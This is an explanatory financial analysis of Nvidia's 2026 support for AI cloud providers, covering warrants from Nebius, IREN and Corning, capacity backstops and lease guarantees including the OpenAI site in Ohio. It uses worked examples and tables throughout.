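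Investors call such a warrant "pre-funded" because the buyer pays nearly the full share price on the first day. The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026) put the number of shares at 21,065,936, which makes the price about $95 each. Nvidia can turn the entire warrant into shares by paying Nebius another $2,107. It also agreed to a six-month lock-up, during which it could not sell.

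The holder of a pre-funded warrant usually can't vote until it exercises the warrant. Investors sometimes choose this form to stay below an ownership threshold or to give regulators time to review the purchase, though it isn't clear whether Nvidia had either reason. The form makes little difference to Nebius, because it has the cash. Nvidia also agreed to provide technical reviews and designs for AI clusters, according to SiliconANGLE.

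An ordinary warrant such as IREN's is very different from a share purchase. Suppose Nvidia can either buy 20 million shares in a neocloud at $100 each or get a free warrant to buy them at that price. If the share price falls to $50, Nvidia has a $1 billion paper loss on the purchase, while the neocloud still has the $2 billion it received. With the warrant, Nvidia loses nothing, but the neocloud receives no money. If the price rises to $150, Nvidia gains $1 billion either way, but with the warrant it may not pay the $2 billion for years.

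A warrant tends to bring in cash when the company needs it least. An AI cloud company can usually raise money from other investors when its shares are well above the exercise price, but it can't rely on Nvidia to exercise the warrant if they have collapsed. CoreWeave instead sold shares to Nvidia outright and received $2 billion after its share price had fallen 30%.

The deals also differ in their cost to existing shareholders. CoreWeave sold its shares at a discount worth perhaps $130 million and received $2 billion. IREN granted a right worth perhaps five to eight times that discount and received little or no cash for it, though the same deal also brought it a cloud contract. CoreWeave already had a cloud contract with Nvidia from 2025, which may be one reason it didn't have to grant a warrant.

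One day before the IREN announcement, Nvidia bought both pre-funded and ordinary warrants from Corning, which makes optical fiber and supplies data center cables but doesn't rent out computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Inks $500 Million Deal for Shares in Fiber Maker Corning* (2026) reported that Nvidia paid $500 million for the right to buy up to 3 million shares at $0.0001 each and up to 15 million at $180. According to Sherwood News' *corning spikes after nvidia invests 500 million in the fiber optics company*, the pre-funded warrants accounted for most of that sum. Nvidia therefore paid little for the ordinary warrants, much as with IREN. In return, Corning got a partner for a tenfold increase in its American capacity to make optical connections.

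### How Nvidia accounts for its warrants

In its filing for the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia reported that it had received "public company warrants" during the quarter, with a notional value of $4.8 billion and a fair value of $824 million. The warrants last three to five years. Nvidia did not name the companies that issued them.

The notional value of a warrant is the number of shares multiplied by the exercise price, which is what Nvidia would pay to exercise it in full. Corning's ordinary warrants come to $2.7 billion (15 million shares at $180) and IREN's to $2.1 billion (30 million at $70), for a total of exactly $4.8 billion. Both companies announced their deals in May, within the quarter. Corning's warrants run for three years and IREN's for five. These two deals very likely make up the whole amount. Corning's pre-funded warrants would add only $300.

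The Nebius warrant almost certainly appears elsewhere. Nvidia received it in the previous quarter, and its notional value is $2,107. Nvidia groups some warrants that are not registered for public trading with its shares in listed companies, and that group was worth $10.8 billion in July. A pre-funded warrant would fit there because its value moves almost exactly with the share price.

Fair value is an estimate of what the warrants would sell for. If the two deals do make up the total, Nvidia valued IREN's and Corning's ordinary warrants at $824 million combined, and IREN's alone at less than that. Under the Black-Scholes formula, IREN's warrant alone was worth $0.7 billion to $1.0 billion in May. Nvidia's figure is probably lower because share prices had changed, Nvidia assumed smaller price swings, or undisclosed conditions make the warrants less valuable. Nvidia classifies the valuation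 as Level 3, the accounting category for estimates that depend heavily on inputs that can't be observed in a market.

Nvidia also wrote that it had recorded the warrants as assets "with the corresponding benefit substantially deferred", so it did not report most of their initial value as immediate profit. Deferral makes sense for a warrant that comes with a commercial deal. When a customer gives its supplier a warrant, it is in effect paying part of the price, which the supplier earns over time by delivering the goods. A warrant from a supplier works more like a discount on future purchases.

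Later changes in a warrant's value affect Nvidia's profit. Suppose Nvidia receives a warrant worth $500 million, pays nothing for it and defers the entire benefit, so its profit doesn't change that day. If the warrant falls to $300 million by the next quarter, Nvidia reports a $200 million loss, even though it has spent no cash. If the warrant expires worthless, the reported losses reach $500 million, but Nvidia will have recognized the deferred $500 million as a benefit at some point, so the two cancel out.

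A warrant does not oblige Nvidia to buy shares, but the same filing includes a $1.0 billion "equity forward contract". A forward normally obliges the buyer to buy the shares at a later date, whatever they are worth by then. Nvidia did not name the company involved.

### The neocloud stakes in proportion

By its July quarter, Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers, according to Dina's summary of an analysis by The Information. CoreWeave and Nebius account for about $4 billion of that. The total may also include IREN's $2.1 billion, which Nvidia may never spend. If it does, all the other providers together account for about $1 billion. If it doesn't, they account for about $3 billion.

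According to the same analysis, Nvidia had more than $170 billion at risk in its backing of neoclouds and other large customers. Direct investments in neoclouds make up about 4% of this. The rest is guarantees and promises to lease or rent capacity, which may cost Nvidia much less than their face value.

The neocloud stakes are also a small part of Nvidia's investments in other companies, which were worth about $99 billion in July. Nvidia's balance sheet breaks this down into $42.8 billion of shares and similar holdings in listed companies, another $5.0 billion that it can't sell until as late as December 2027, and $51.2 billion of mostly private investments. The $7 billion invested in or promised to neoclouds would be about 7% of the total, though the comparison is rough because the $99 billion is an estimate of current value.

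The $99 billion includes shares in suppliers such as Corning, so Dina's description of it as shares in companies that buy Nvidia's chips is too narrow. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Nvidia describing its investments as focused on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". The labs include OpenAI and Anthropic. Infrastructure financiers fund data centers, so some of Nvidia's investment in them may reach neoclouds indirectly. Nvidia had $3.3 billion invested in these financiers in July.

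As of July, Nvidia had promised to invest another $25 billion in equity, subject to conditions, and expected to pay $18 billion of that by January 2027. It listed the recipients as AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. It did not mention AI clouds as a group, but a private AI cloud company could still be among the recipients.

By October 25 the portfolio had reached $109.7 billion, according to webindia123. This figure appears to leave out shares that Nvidia can't sell for a long time, so the comparable July total is $93.9 billion. The increase of $15.8 billion is almost the same as the $15.7 billion that Nvidia spent on shares during the quarter. Rising valuations had added $23.7 billion to Nvidia's profit in the first half of the fiscal year, about a sixth of its income before tax, but the gain in the October quarter was only $1.8 billion.

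James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and its investments. Nvidia's exposure to neoclouds comes far more from sales than from investments. Losing the entire $7 billion would cost Nvidia about 11% of its net income in the October quarter. Losing orders for one gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment would cost it $40 billion of revenue and, at its October margin, about $30 billion of gross profit.

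## Nvidia's promises to rent capacity back

Nvidia's share purchases gave CoreWeave and Nebius cash to spend on data centers. A neocloud can also borrow against Nvidia's promises to rent computing power, because they will bring it income later. By July 26, 2026, Nvidia had committed $65 billion to renting computing power, about nine times the $7 billion it had invested or agreed to invest in AI cloud providers.

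In its filing for that quarter, Nvidia splits the $65 billion into two kinds of agreement. It committed $29 billion to cloud service agreements, under which it rents computers for its own research, and $36 billion to AI cloud agreements, which support neoclouds. Under the AI cloud agreements, Nvidia hopes other customers will rent the computers, and it pays for any they don't.

### Renting for research and renting as support

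The table shows the payments, in billions of dollars, and when they would fall due. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2028 begins in early 2027.

| Fiscal year | Cloud service agreements (own research) | AI cloud agreements (support for neoclouds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rest of 2027 | 3 | 0 |
| 2028 | 8 | 6 |
| 2029 | 7 | 8 |
| 2030 | 6 | 7 |
| 2031 | 4 | 6 |
| 2032 and later | 1 | 9 |
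| Total | 29 | 36 |

Nvidia uses the research rentals to develop software for self-driving cars and open AI models, including Nemotron for language, Cosmos for simulating physical surroundings, and GR00T for controlling humanoid robots. The $8 billion due in fiscal 2028 is large even for Nvidia. It equals about 30% of the company's current yearly spending on research and development, based on the $13.4 billion it spent in the first half of fiscal 2027. But the figure is believable, because training models takes enormous amounts of computing power.

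Nvidia doesn't name the companies it rents from. Some may be hyperscalers, so part of the $29 billion may not support neoclouds. When Nvidia rents research capacity from a neocloud, the neocloud also gains a customer that lenders trust.

The AI cloud agreements start later and last longer. Almost none of the money is due before February 2027, and a quarter is due after January 2031. This makes sense if many of the data centers are still under construction. At the price in IREN's contract, $680 million a year for 60 megawatts, the $8 billion for fiscal 2029 would rent about 700 megawatts. Nvidia's neocloud partners expected to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, so the agreements probably cover around a tenth of the sector's capacity or less, though they would cover more if Nvidia's promised rates are well below IREN's price.

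The Information counted $164.5 billion of Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments to data centers as of July, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on Nvidia's support for neoclouds (Parekh, 2026). That total matches the sum of the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements, $108.5 billion of lease guarantees and $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others, so it leaves out the $29 billion of research rentals.

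### Where IREN's contract belongs

IREN's $3.4 billion contract is most likely part of the $29 billion. As IREN describes it, Nvidia rents the capacity outright. IREN has announced neither a right to take the capacity back and sell it to someone else nor a share of revenue for Nvidia, both of which are central to the AI cloud agreements.

The payment dates are weaker evidence. If the service runs from spring 2027 to spring 2032, Nvidia would owe IREN about $0.8 billion after January 2031. Nvidia's research rentals for that period total $1 billion, rounded to the nearest billion. IREN's contract could be part of that total, but it would have to make up most of it. That is plausible because most of Nvidia's other research rentals seem to end sooner.

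The contract may also fit with Nvidia's AI cloud agreements. Nvidia describes these as agreements in which the neocloud buys Nvidia products and Nvidia commits to rent capacity, and IREN is buying Nvidia systems through Dell to serve the contract. Neither company has publicly said which group the contract belongs to.

The answer matters for IREN because rents have risen since May. IREN reported that recent contracts bring in more than $20 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, if about 40 of the 60 megawatts reach the computers, the capacity Nvidia rents might now bring in $800 million a year, $120 million more than Nvidia pays. A neocloud with an AI cloud agreement could take a higher offer. If IREN's contract is an ordinary rental, IREN has to keep serving Nvidia at the old price, although it also keeps all of the revenue.

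Whether the contract is a research rental also affects any total of Nvidia's support. If it is, The Information's figure of more than $170 billion, which includes direct investments, excludes the contract.

### How a backstop works

An AI cloud agreement is a capacity backstop. The neocloud buys Nvidia systems, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and Nvidia commits to rent computing power from it for several years. Some agreements cover only part of a facility, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026).

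The neocloud then looks for customers who will pay more than Nvidia. When it finds one, it can "unilaterally stop providing" the capacity to Nvidia and sell it to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers use the capacity or as Nvidia uses it for its own research.

Nvidia also takes a share of the revenue from those other customers if the neocloud meets agreed criteria. EconoTimes reports that in some agreements the sharing starts once revenue passes a threshold. Nvidia has not published the thresholds, the percentages or the rents it has promised to pay.

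A backstop gives the neocloud a put option, which is a right to sell something at a fixed price. The neocloud will use it when customers are scarce or rents are low, so Nvidia tends to get the capacity when demand is weak. Unlike a warrant, a backstop pays the neocloud the most in a bad market, when it most needs the money.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a neocloud buys $1 billion of Nvidia equipment and borrows $800 million of that at 8% interest. It repays the loan over five years at $200 million a year, including interest. Electricity, staff and the building cost another $60 million a year. If the neocloud sold all its capacity, customers would pay it $400 million a year.

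Nvidia promises to rent any unsold capacity for five years, at a rate that comes to $270 million a year for the whole site. In return, it gets 25% of customer revenue above $300 million a year. The table shows one year's cash in millions of dollars. For simplicity, it keeps running costs the same when computers sit idle.

| | Fully sold | 70% sold | Unsold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers pay the neocloud | 400 | 280 | 0 |
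| Nvidia pays the neocloud | 0 | 81 | 270 |
| The neocloud pays Nvidia its revenue share | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| The neocloud pays running costs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The neocloud pays the lender | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **The neocloud keeps** | **115** | **101** | **10** |
| The neocloud would keep without Nvidia's promise | 140 | 20 | −260 |

The lender gets its $200 million in all three cases if Nvidia backs the site. An unsold site would bring in nothing without Nvidia's promise, and the neocloud would soon default. The promise costs the neocloud $25 million in the best case, but leaves it $81 million better off at 70% sold and is worth $270 million a year if the site stays empty.

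The agreement also gives the neocloud less reason to find customers. Selling the last 30% of its capacity brings in another $120 million from customers, but the neocloud keeps only $14 million of it, because it loses $81 million of rent from Nvidia and starts paying the revenue share. Nvidia could reduce the problem by promising a lower rent or covering less of the capacity, but the promise would then be worth less to the lender.

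A backstop can also hold up prices. This neocloud would have no reason to rent to anyone for less than Nvidia pays, which is about two-thirds of the market price in the example. If rents fell below that level, it would rent the capacity to Nvidia instead. In a glut, backstops would therefore stop some neoclouds from cutting prices further, which would help other GPU owners and hurt customers who rent GPUs.

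Nvidia's profit on the equipment would offset some or all of the rent. At its October-quarter gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia makes about $750 million in gross profit on $1 billion of equipment. If customers rented 70% of the capacity for five years, Nvidia would pay $405 million in rent and still come out ahead. If there were no customers for five years, it would pay $1.35 billion, $600 million more than it made on the sale, unless it found a use for the computers. With no customers, the rent would equal the gross profit after a little under three years.

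As with the share purchases, that comparison is too generous if Nvidia could have sold the equipment to someone else anyway.

### Why lenders value a promise that may never cost Nvidia anything

A lender has to decide on a loan before it knows how much of the site's capacity will sell, so a cautious one might count only income already under contract. The new site in the example has no customers, so the neocloud couldn't borrow anything on that basis. Nvidia's promise assures it of $270 million a year, or $210 million after running costs, which is enough to repay a five-year loan of about $840 million at 8%.

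The neocloud can therefore borrow before it has customers and look for them while it builds, including smaller ones that would not sign a five-year contract. If it finds enough customers, Nvidia pays no rent, even though its promise made the loan possible.

Nvidia's promise can also lower the interest rate. IREN pays 6% on its Microsoft loan and 9% on its Mackenzie loan. On the $800 million loan in the example, paying 6% instead of 9% would cut the yearly payment from $206 million to $190 million. That $16 million saving would cover about two-thirds of the revenue share that Nvidia collects when the site is full.

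However, a backstop still leaves the lender with some risk. Nvidia has promised to rent computing power, so it presumably owes nothing for a data center that isn't finished or doesn't work. The lender depends on the neocloud to build the site on time and keep it running. A lease guarantee instead obliges Nvidia to make certain payments to a landlord when a tenant defaults.

The lender also needs to know what would happen to Nvidia's promise if the neocloud went bankrupt. The lender would probably want the right to bring in another operator and keep collecting Nvidia's rent. Without that right, the promise could lapse just when the lender needed it. Nvidia hasn't disclosed whether its agreements allow this.

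### The 2025 agreement with CoreWeave

Nvidia had rented its own chips back from CoreWeave before it offered backstops. Parekh describes a $1.3 billion deal called Project Osprey. By his account, Nvidia was CoreWeave's second-largest customer around the time CoreWeave went public in March 2025.

In September 2025 Nvidia and CoreWeave signed a new order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. According to a Form 8-K CoreWeave filed that month, until April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's own customers don't use, subject to certain conditions. Spread evenly over the period, the $6.3 billion comes to a little under $1 billion a year.

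Nvidia received no shares for its $6.3 billion order in 2025, which carries different risks from its $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares in January 2026. Nvidia has already spent the $2 billion and could lose all of it if the shares became worthless. Its spending under the order depends on how much capacity CoreWeave can't sell. Nvidia may pay nothing if other customers take all the capacity, and it can use any computing power it does pay for. If CoreWeave failed so badly that it could no longer provide the service, Nvidia's duty to pay for it would presumably end.

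The CoreWeave order works much like the AI cloud agreements in Nvidia's July filing. If its full initial value were still outstanding, it would be about a sixth of the $36 billion. The order was already in force in 2026, but Nvidia expected to pay almost nothing under its AI cloud agreements before February 2027. Either CoreWeave had sold nearly all of the capacity for that period, or it had not finished building it, or Nvidia counts the order elsewhere.

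The first explanation fits the shortage of computing power in 2026, and would mean that the backstop had cost Nvidia little up to then. But a shortage hardly tests the backstop, and the order has more than five years left to run.

CoreWeave did not mention a revenue share for Nvidia when it announced the order. Revenue sharing seems to have become a regular part of these agreements in 2026, when Nvidia began offering backstops to younger companies with fewer customers.

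### Firmus and shorter support

One of those companies was Firmus, in Australia. In June 2026, Nvidia agreed to backstop Firmus's purchase of server racks containing at least 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. Parekh, citing The Information, puts the cost of the racks at about $15 billion and says the deal includes revenue sharing.

The $15 billion is an estimate of what Firmus would pay for equipment. The amount Nvidia promised to pay Firmus could be higher or lower, depending on the rent, the length of the agreement and how much capacity it covers. The deal falls within Nvidia's July quarter, so it is probably part of the $36 billion, but its share of that total is unknown.

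The estimate works out at about $88,000 per GPU, including the GPU's share of everything else in the rack. To recover that over five years, Firmus would have to charge about $2 an hour per GPU, even if every GPU were rented out the whole time. Electricity, the building, staff and interest would add to that. A backstop that paid much less than $2 an hour per GPU across the whole site would leave lenders relying on other customers or on the resale value of five-year-old chips.

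The backstop did not make Firmus attractive enough to stock market investors, and in October the company called off a listing in which it had reportedly sought $5 billion. There may have been many reasons, but a backstop is worth less to shareholders than to lenders. In the worked example, if the site is empty, the lender is still paid in full, but the neocloud keeps only $10 million a year on a $200 million investment, so its shareholders would lose most of their money.

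By October, Nvidia had also begun offering neoclouds shorter credit support in exchange for a smaller share of their revenue, according to the same reporting. The new terms are not public, but the example can illustrate the trade. Suppose Nvidia's promise lasts three years instead of five and its revenue share falls from 25% to 10%.

The neocloud would keep another $15 million each year it sold out. The most Nvidia could owe would drop from $1.35 billion to $810 million. But the neocloud would still owe about $360 million on its loan when the promise ended. A lender that counted only the income from Nvidia would lend about $540 million instead of $840 million, because the loan would have to be repaid in three years.

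A neocloud that expects to sell out quickly would probably welcome this trade, because it mainly needs help before its first customers sign and would rather not pay Nvidia for protection it doesn't expect to use. A neocloud that has trouble finding customers would be better off with five years of support. The shorter terms also protect Nvidia from the later years, when the chips are older and their rents are hardest to predict.

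Larger neoclouds may not need a backstop. In mid-October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said CoreWeave would not need another one. A company with many customers can borrow against their contracts, so it has less reason to give Nvidia part of its revenue.

### The totals in October

Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds appear to have fallen after July, from $36 billion to $32 billion. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) attributes the $32 billion figure to Nvidia's October-quarter disclosures, and it is very likely the same measure as the July figure. Tunguz puts all of Nvidia's cloud and data center lease commitments at $102 billion, including the $32 billion.

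| Nvidia's commitments, in billions of dollars | July 26 | October 25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI cloud agreements | 36 | 32 |
| Cloud service agreements for its own research | 29 | |
| Data center leases that have not started | 45 | |
| Research rentals and leases combined | 74 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 102 |

The October figure of $70 billion is the total minus the AI cloud agreements. Tunguz does not divide it between research rentals and leases, so it is unclear whether the $29 billion for research rose or fell. The comparison is also valid only if Nvidia counted the same things in both quarters.

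Nvidia's commitments under the AI cloud agreements fell by $4 billion, which could be good or bad for neoclouds. Nvidia had expected to pay almost nothing under the agreements during the period, so its payments can't explain much of the drop. Neoclouds may have sold capacity to other customers, which automatically reduces Nvidia's commitment. Nvidia may also have shortened or canceled some agreements. Any new backstops would have raised the total, so the reductions could have been larger than $4 billion.

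Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, who was also interim chief executive when the company reported its October results, promised to be "disciplined & selective" about future support. According to Tunguz, she wanted neoclouds to bring their own capital and buildings that already had power. He expects a stricter policy to slow the growth of smaller companies that are short of money. That seems likely, since the neoclouds that meet these conditions are also the ones that can borrow most easily without Nvidia.

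Nvidia can afford the promises it has already made. In August, according to Parekh, Kress told analysts that the "risk is limited" because Nvidia could find other users for the chips and would not have to meet every commitment at the same time. The payment schedule supports her second point. The AI cloud agreements require at most about $8 billion in any fiscal year through 2031, while Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter.

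Her first point is weaker because a backstop costs Nvidia the most when there is too much computing power for rent, and other customers would then be hard to find. Nvidia could use some of the unrented capacity itself. Its existing research rentals fall from $8 billion in fiscal 2028 to $4 billion in fiscal 2031, so in fiscal 2031 it could use perhaps $4 billion of the $6 billion of backstopped capacity without renting more for research than it plans to in fiscal 2028. That would reduce the waste, but Nvidia would still be paying rents agreed in 2026 for chips that were several generations old.

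## Lease guarantees, leases and outside lenders

Nvidia's capacity backstops help neoclouds pay for their computers. Some neoclouds also rent the buildings that house those computers, and landlords want assurance that someone will pay the rent if a young company fails. Nvidia guarantees some of those leases. It has also guaranteed much larger leases for OpenAI, signed leases that it expects others to take over, and begun recruiting investment firms to finance its customers.

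### Guarantees for neoclouds

In a lease guarantee, a neocloud signs a lease with a landlord, and Nvidia agrees to make defined payments to the landlord only if the neocloud defaults. The landlord can then show its bank a lease backed by Nvidia's credit, which makes it easier to borrow for construction. The guarantee covers land, power and the building shell, so it doesn't directly protect lenders who financed the chips.

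In July 2026, Nvidia could owe at most $3.5 billion under all its neocloud guarantees, before subtracting escrow, recoveries or rent from a new tenant. This amount falls as the neoclouds pay their landlords over the guarantees' terms of five to seven years. Data center leases often last much longer, so the guarantees may cover only the early years, when a new company is most likely to fail.

The neoclouds have also placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party holds the money in case of a default. That is about 20% of the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantees. If every neocloud defaulted and Nvidia could use all of the escrow, it would lose at most $2.8 billion. The guarantee is also expensive for the neoclouds, because they can't spend the escrowed cash on chips or construction.

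Suppose a neocloud owes $100 million a year in rent for six years, Nvidia guarantees all of it, and the neocloud keeps $120 million in escrow until the lease ends.

| Neocloud defaults after | Rent still guaranteed | Escrow | Most Nvidia could lose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 years | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| 2 years | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| 4 years | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 5 years | 100 | 120 | 0 |

Nvidia would lose less if the landlord found a new tenant and counted the new rent toward what Nvidia owed. For the default in the second row, if the landlord took a year to find a tenant at the same rent, the shortfall would be $100 million, which the escrow would cover.

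Nvidia's actual exposure hardly changed in the first half of its fiscal year, going from $3.530 billion to $3.529 billion. The neoclouds had therefore probably made few of the payments that the guarantees cover, although new guarantees could have replaced old ones. Nvidia treats the guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. It called their fair value "not significant", so it apparently expected to pay little.

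IREN's May agreement with Nvidia did not include a lease guarantee, which IREN needed less because it already had its own sites.

### The OpenAI guarantees in Ohio

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for leases by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI is not a neocloud, because its main business is making AI models rather than renting out computers. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI and all neoclouds totaled $108.5 billion, of which neoclouds accounted for only 3%.

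The leases are for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, which includes federal land once used for uranium enrichment. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centers. Nvidia's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), says SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation for the site and spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid. The generation will support 8 gigawatts of computers, with the rest going to cooling and other needs.

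Nvidia's filing gives the length of OpenAI's lease with SB Energy as 20 years, as does *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), an announcement by SB Energy's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gave it as 10 years.

OpenAI will be the customer for all 8 gigawatts, but Nvidia's guarantees cover only about 4.25. Nvidia can choose to support the remaining 3.75 in phases but doesn't have to. At the same rate per gigawatt, using the whole option would add about $93 billion.

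In July, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described a plan to guarantee $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, treated the smaller final amount as a sign of concern about artificial demand for chips. But Nvidia could still add back almost two-thirds of the difference by using its option.

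In exchange for the guarantees, the site, one of the largest data center projects in the world, will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. At the Vera Rubin rate of $40 billion per gigawatt, 4.25 gigawatts of capacity would require about $170 billion of Nvidia equipment. OpenAI will probably replace that equipment at least once during a 20-year lease.

Nvidia may keep this exclusivity after its guarantees end. Under the published contract, it lasts at least 20 years from the start of the lease, whether or not the guarantee is still in force. But Nvidia redacted the next sentence, which could contain an exception.

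The contract also gives some evidence that OpenAI could not have leased the site alone, because it says the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. Lawyers often include such statements to make a guarantee easier to enforce, so this doesn't prove that SB Energy would have refused any other arrangement. The statement is consistent with Nvidia's view that AI labs lack the credit to secure large sites by themselves.

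Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) noted in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the company a few months earlier. OpenAI therefore owns part of its landlord, and Nvidia will too. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could have to pay SB Energy under the guarantees and could also lose money on its shares in the company.

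### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

Nvidia published the standard form of the guarantee with its July-quarter filing. Nvidia signs it as guarantor, and a company set up to own the property signs it as landlord. The tenant, an affiliate of OpenAI, signs the lease separately. The tenant's parent company guarantees all of the tenant's obligations, so the landlord has a claim on the parent as well as on Nvidia.

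If OpenAI's affiliate misses a payment, the landlord first has to tell Nvidia about the default, and Nvidia may pay the bill on OpenAI's behalf but doesn't have to. The guarantee is triggered only if the affiliate still hasn't paid when the grace periods end, or becomes insolvent. In both cases the landlord must also have the right to terminate the lease and intend to do so.

Nvidia then gets time to check the landlord's claim, while paying some of the site's costs. Before that time runs out, it can choose among several responses:

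- It can take over the lease, or have another company do so.
- It can make the landlord look for a new tenant.
- It can make the landlord put the property up for sale.
- It can let the lease end.
- It can put off the decision for up to a year and keep paying certain costs.

The formula for Nvidia's final payment is redacted. The contract's title, "Residual Value Guaranty", and its definitions suggest that Nvidia covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum value for the property and what the landlord can get for it. For example, if the guaranteed value were $10 billion and the property were sold for $7 billion, Nvidia would owe about $3 billion.

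If Nvidia takes over the lease instead, it doesn't owe that lump sum, but it has to pay the rent and find a use for the data center. This could be cheaper if another AI lab wanted the space. Nvidia could also use the site for its own research, though 4.25 gigawatts would be far more than it needs. Its $29 billion of research rentals would pay for only about 0.5 gigawatts for five years at the price in IREN's contract.

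The landlord has to use OpenAI's security deposit and any payments from a reserve account for its debts before asking Nvidia to cover the site's running costs. It also has to seek payment from the tenant's insurance and the parent company while it pursues Nvidia. Whatever it collects from them reduces the limit on what Nvidia can owe, and anything it collects after Nvidia has paid goes to Nvidia.

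OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses. This gives Nvidia limited protection, because Nvidia would normally have to pay only when OpenAI was short of money. Nvidia warned its investors that it might not recover the full amount or might recover it late.

SB Energy bears most of the construction risk. Nvidia doesn't have to cover the landlord's loss until the data center meets agreed readiness conditions, even if OpenAI has already defaulted. The contract defines a payment for a termination before that point, but the amount is redacted. Nvidia can also refuse to cover obligations that OpenAI and SB Energy add to the lease without its consent.

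The guarantees last as long as the leases, but OpenAI can release Nvidia early by achieving a satisfactory credit rating or by giving the landlord a letter of credit or similar promise from a highly rated bank. The required ratings are redacted. Nvidia will probably stop guaranteeing the leases within a few years if OpenAI does well, but it will still be responsible for them if OpenAI struggles.

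### How much Nvidia could owe over time

The Ohio guarantees are capped at $105 billion combined. Each one generally takes effect when its lease starts, so the total guaranteed grows as SB Energy finishes each of nine phases. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. The amount guaranteed for each phase falls over its 20-year lease as OpenAI pays.

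Nvidia may therefore never owe the full $105 billion at any one time. Suppose the nine phases are equal, SB Energy finishes one every six months, and the guarantee for each falls by the same amount every year for 20 years. Nvidia's exposure, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Years after the first phase is ready | Phases ready | Maximum exposure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 |
| 4 | 9 | 95 |
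| 10 | 9 | 63 |
| 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 24 | 9 | 0 |

The actual schedule is not public. If the guaranteed amounts fell slowly at first, as the balance on a mortgage does, the peak would be closer to $105 billion.

A $95 billion loss would be about one and a half times the $65.3 billion in net income Nvidia reported for the October quarter. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because buildings with that much power would keep some of their value. But OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for computing power was weak, and the landlord would then have to find tenants for several gigawatts at once.

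### Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on

Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data center leases as the tenant, and it expects to reassign them to other companies. These leases last about 15 years and should start between early 2027 and January 2029, depending on construction. They are separate from the $25 billion of future leases that Nvidia plans to use mainly for its own engineering and testing.

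Nvidia pays on a guarantee only after someone else has defaulted, but it owes the rent on these leases from the start unless another company takes over. Dollar for dollar, the $20 billion in leases is therefore more likely to cost Nvidia money than the $105 billion in guarantees.

If nobody took the leases, Nvidia would owe an average of about $1.3 billion a year, with only $3 billion of the $20 billion total due before February 2031. Nvidia could easily afford this, and it could put its own computers in the buildings or sublet them. If it sublet them all for 70% of the rent, it would lose about $400 million a year, or $6 billion in total.

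Nvidia may remain responsible for a lease after passing it on to another company. Under many commercial leases, the original tenant still has to pay if the new one defaults, unless the landlord agrees to release the original tenant. Nvidia has not said whether its landlords would release it. If they didn't, each reassigned lease would work much like another lease guarantee.

Nvidia's growing supply commitments give it a reason to reserve buildings before it knows who will use them. Its commitments to buy memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the July quarter. Customers can't install the resulting chips without powered buildings, and Nvidia says less wealthy customers have trouble securing those buildings. It expects large cloud providers and other investment-grade companies to keep finding their own sites.

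### Outside lenders

Nvidia also wants other investors to provide much more of the money. In August 2026, it announced partnerships with the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. At the rough cost of $50 billion per gigawatt used earlier for CoreWeave, that would pay for about 10 gigawatts. Nvidia's neocloud partners together expected to have 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

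The companies have signed only memorandums of understanding, which state their intentions. The money is "subject to definitive agreements", and Nvidia warned that these might never be signed. The announcement therefore doesn't give any neocloud a loan or add the $500 billion to Nvidia's own commitments.

Under the plan, the investment firms would raise the money and decide for themselves which projects to finance. If a project failed, they and their investors would bear most of the losses. This would make the financing less circular than a guarantee or a share purchase by Nvidia, because an outsider risking its own money would have to believe in the project.

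Nvidia may still take on part of the risk. It can decide case by case whether to offer "limited residual-value support" for a portion of a project, which means covering part of the loss if equipment or property is worth less than expected at the end of a loan or lease.

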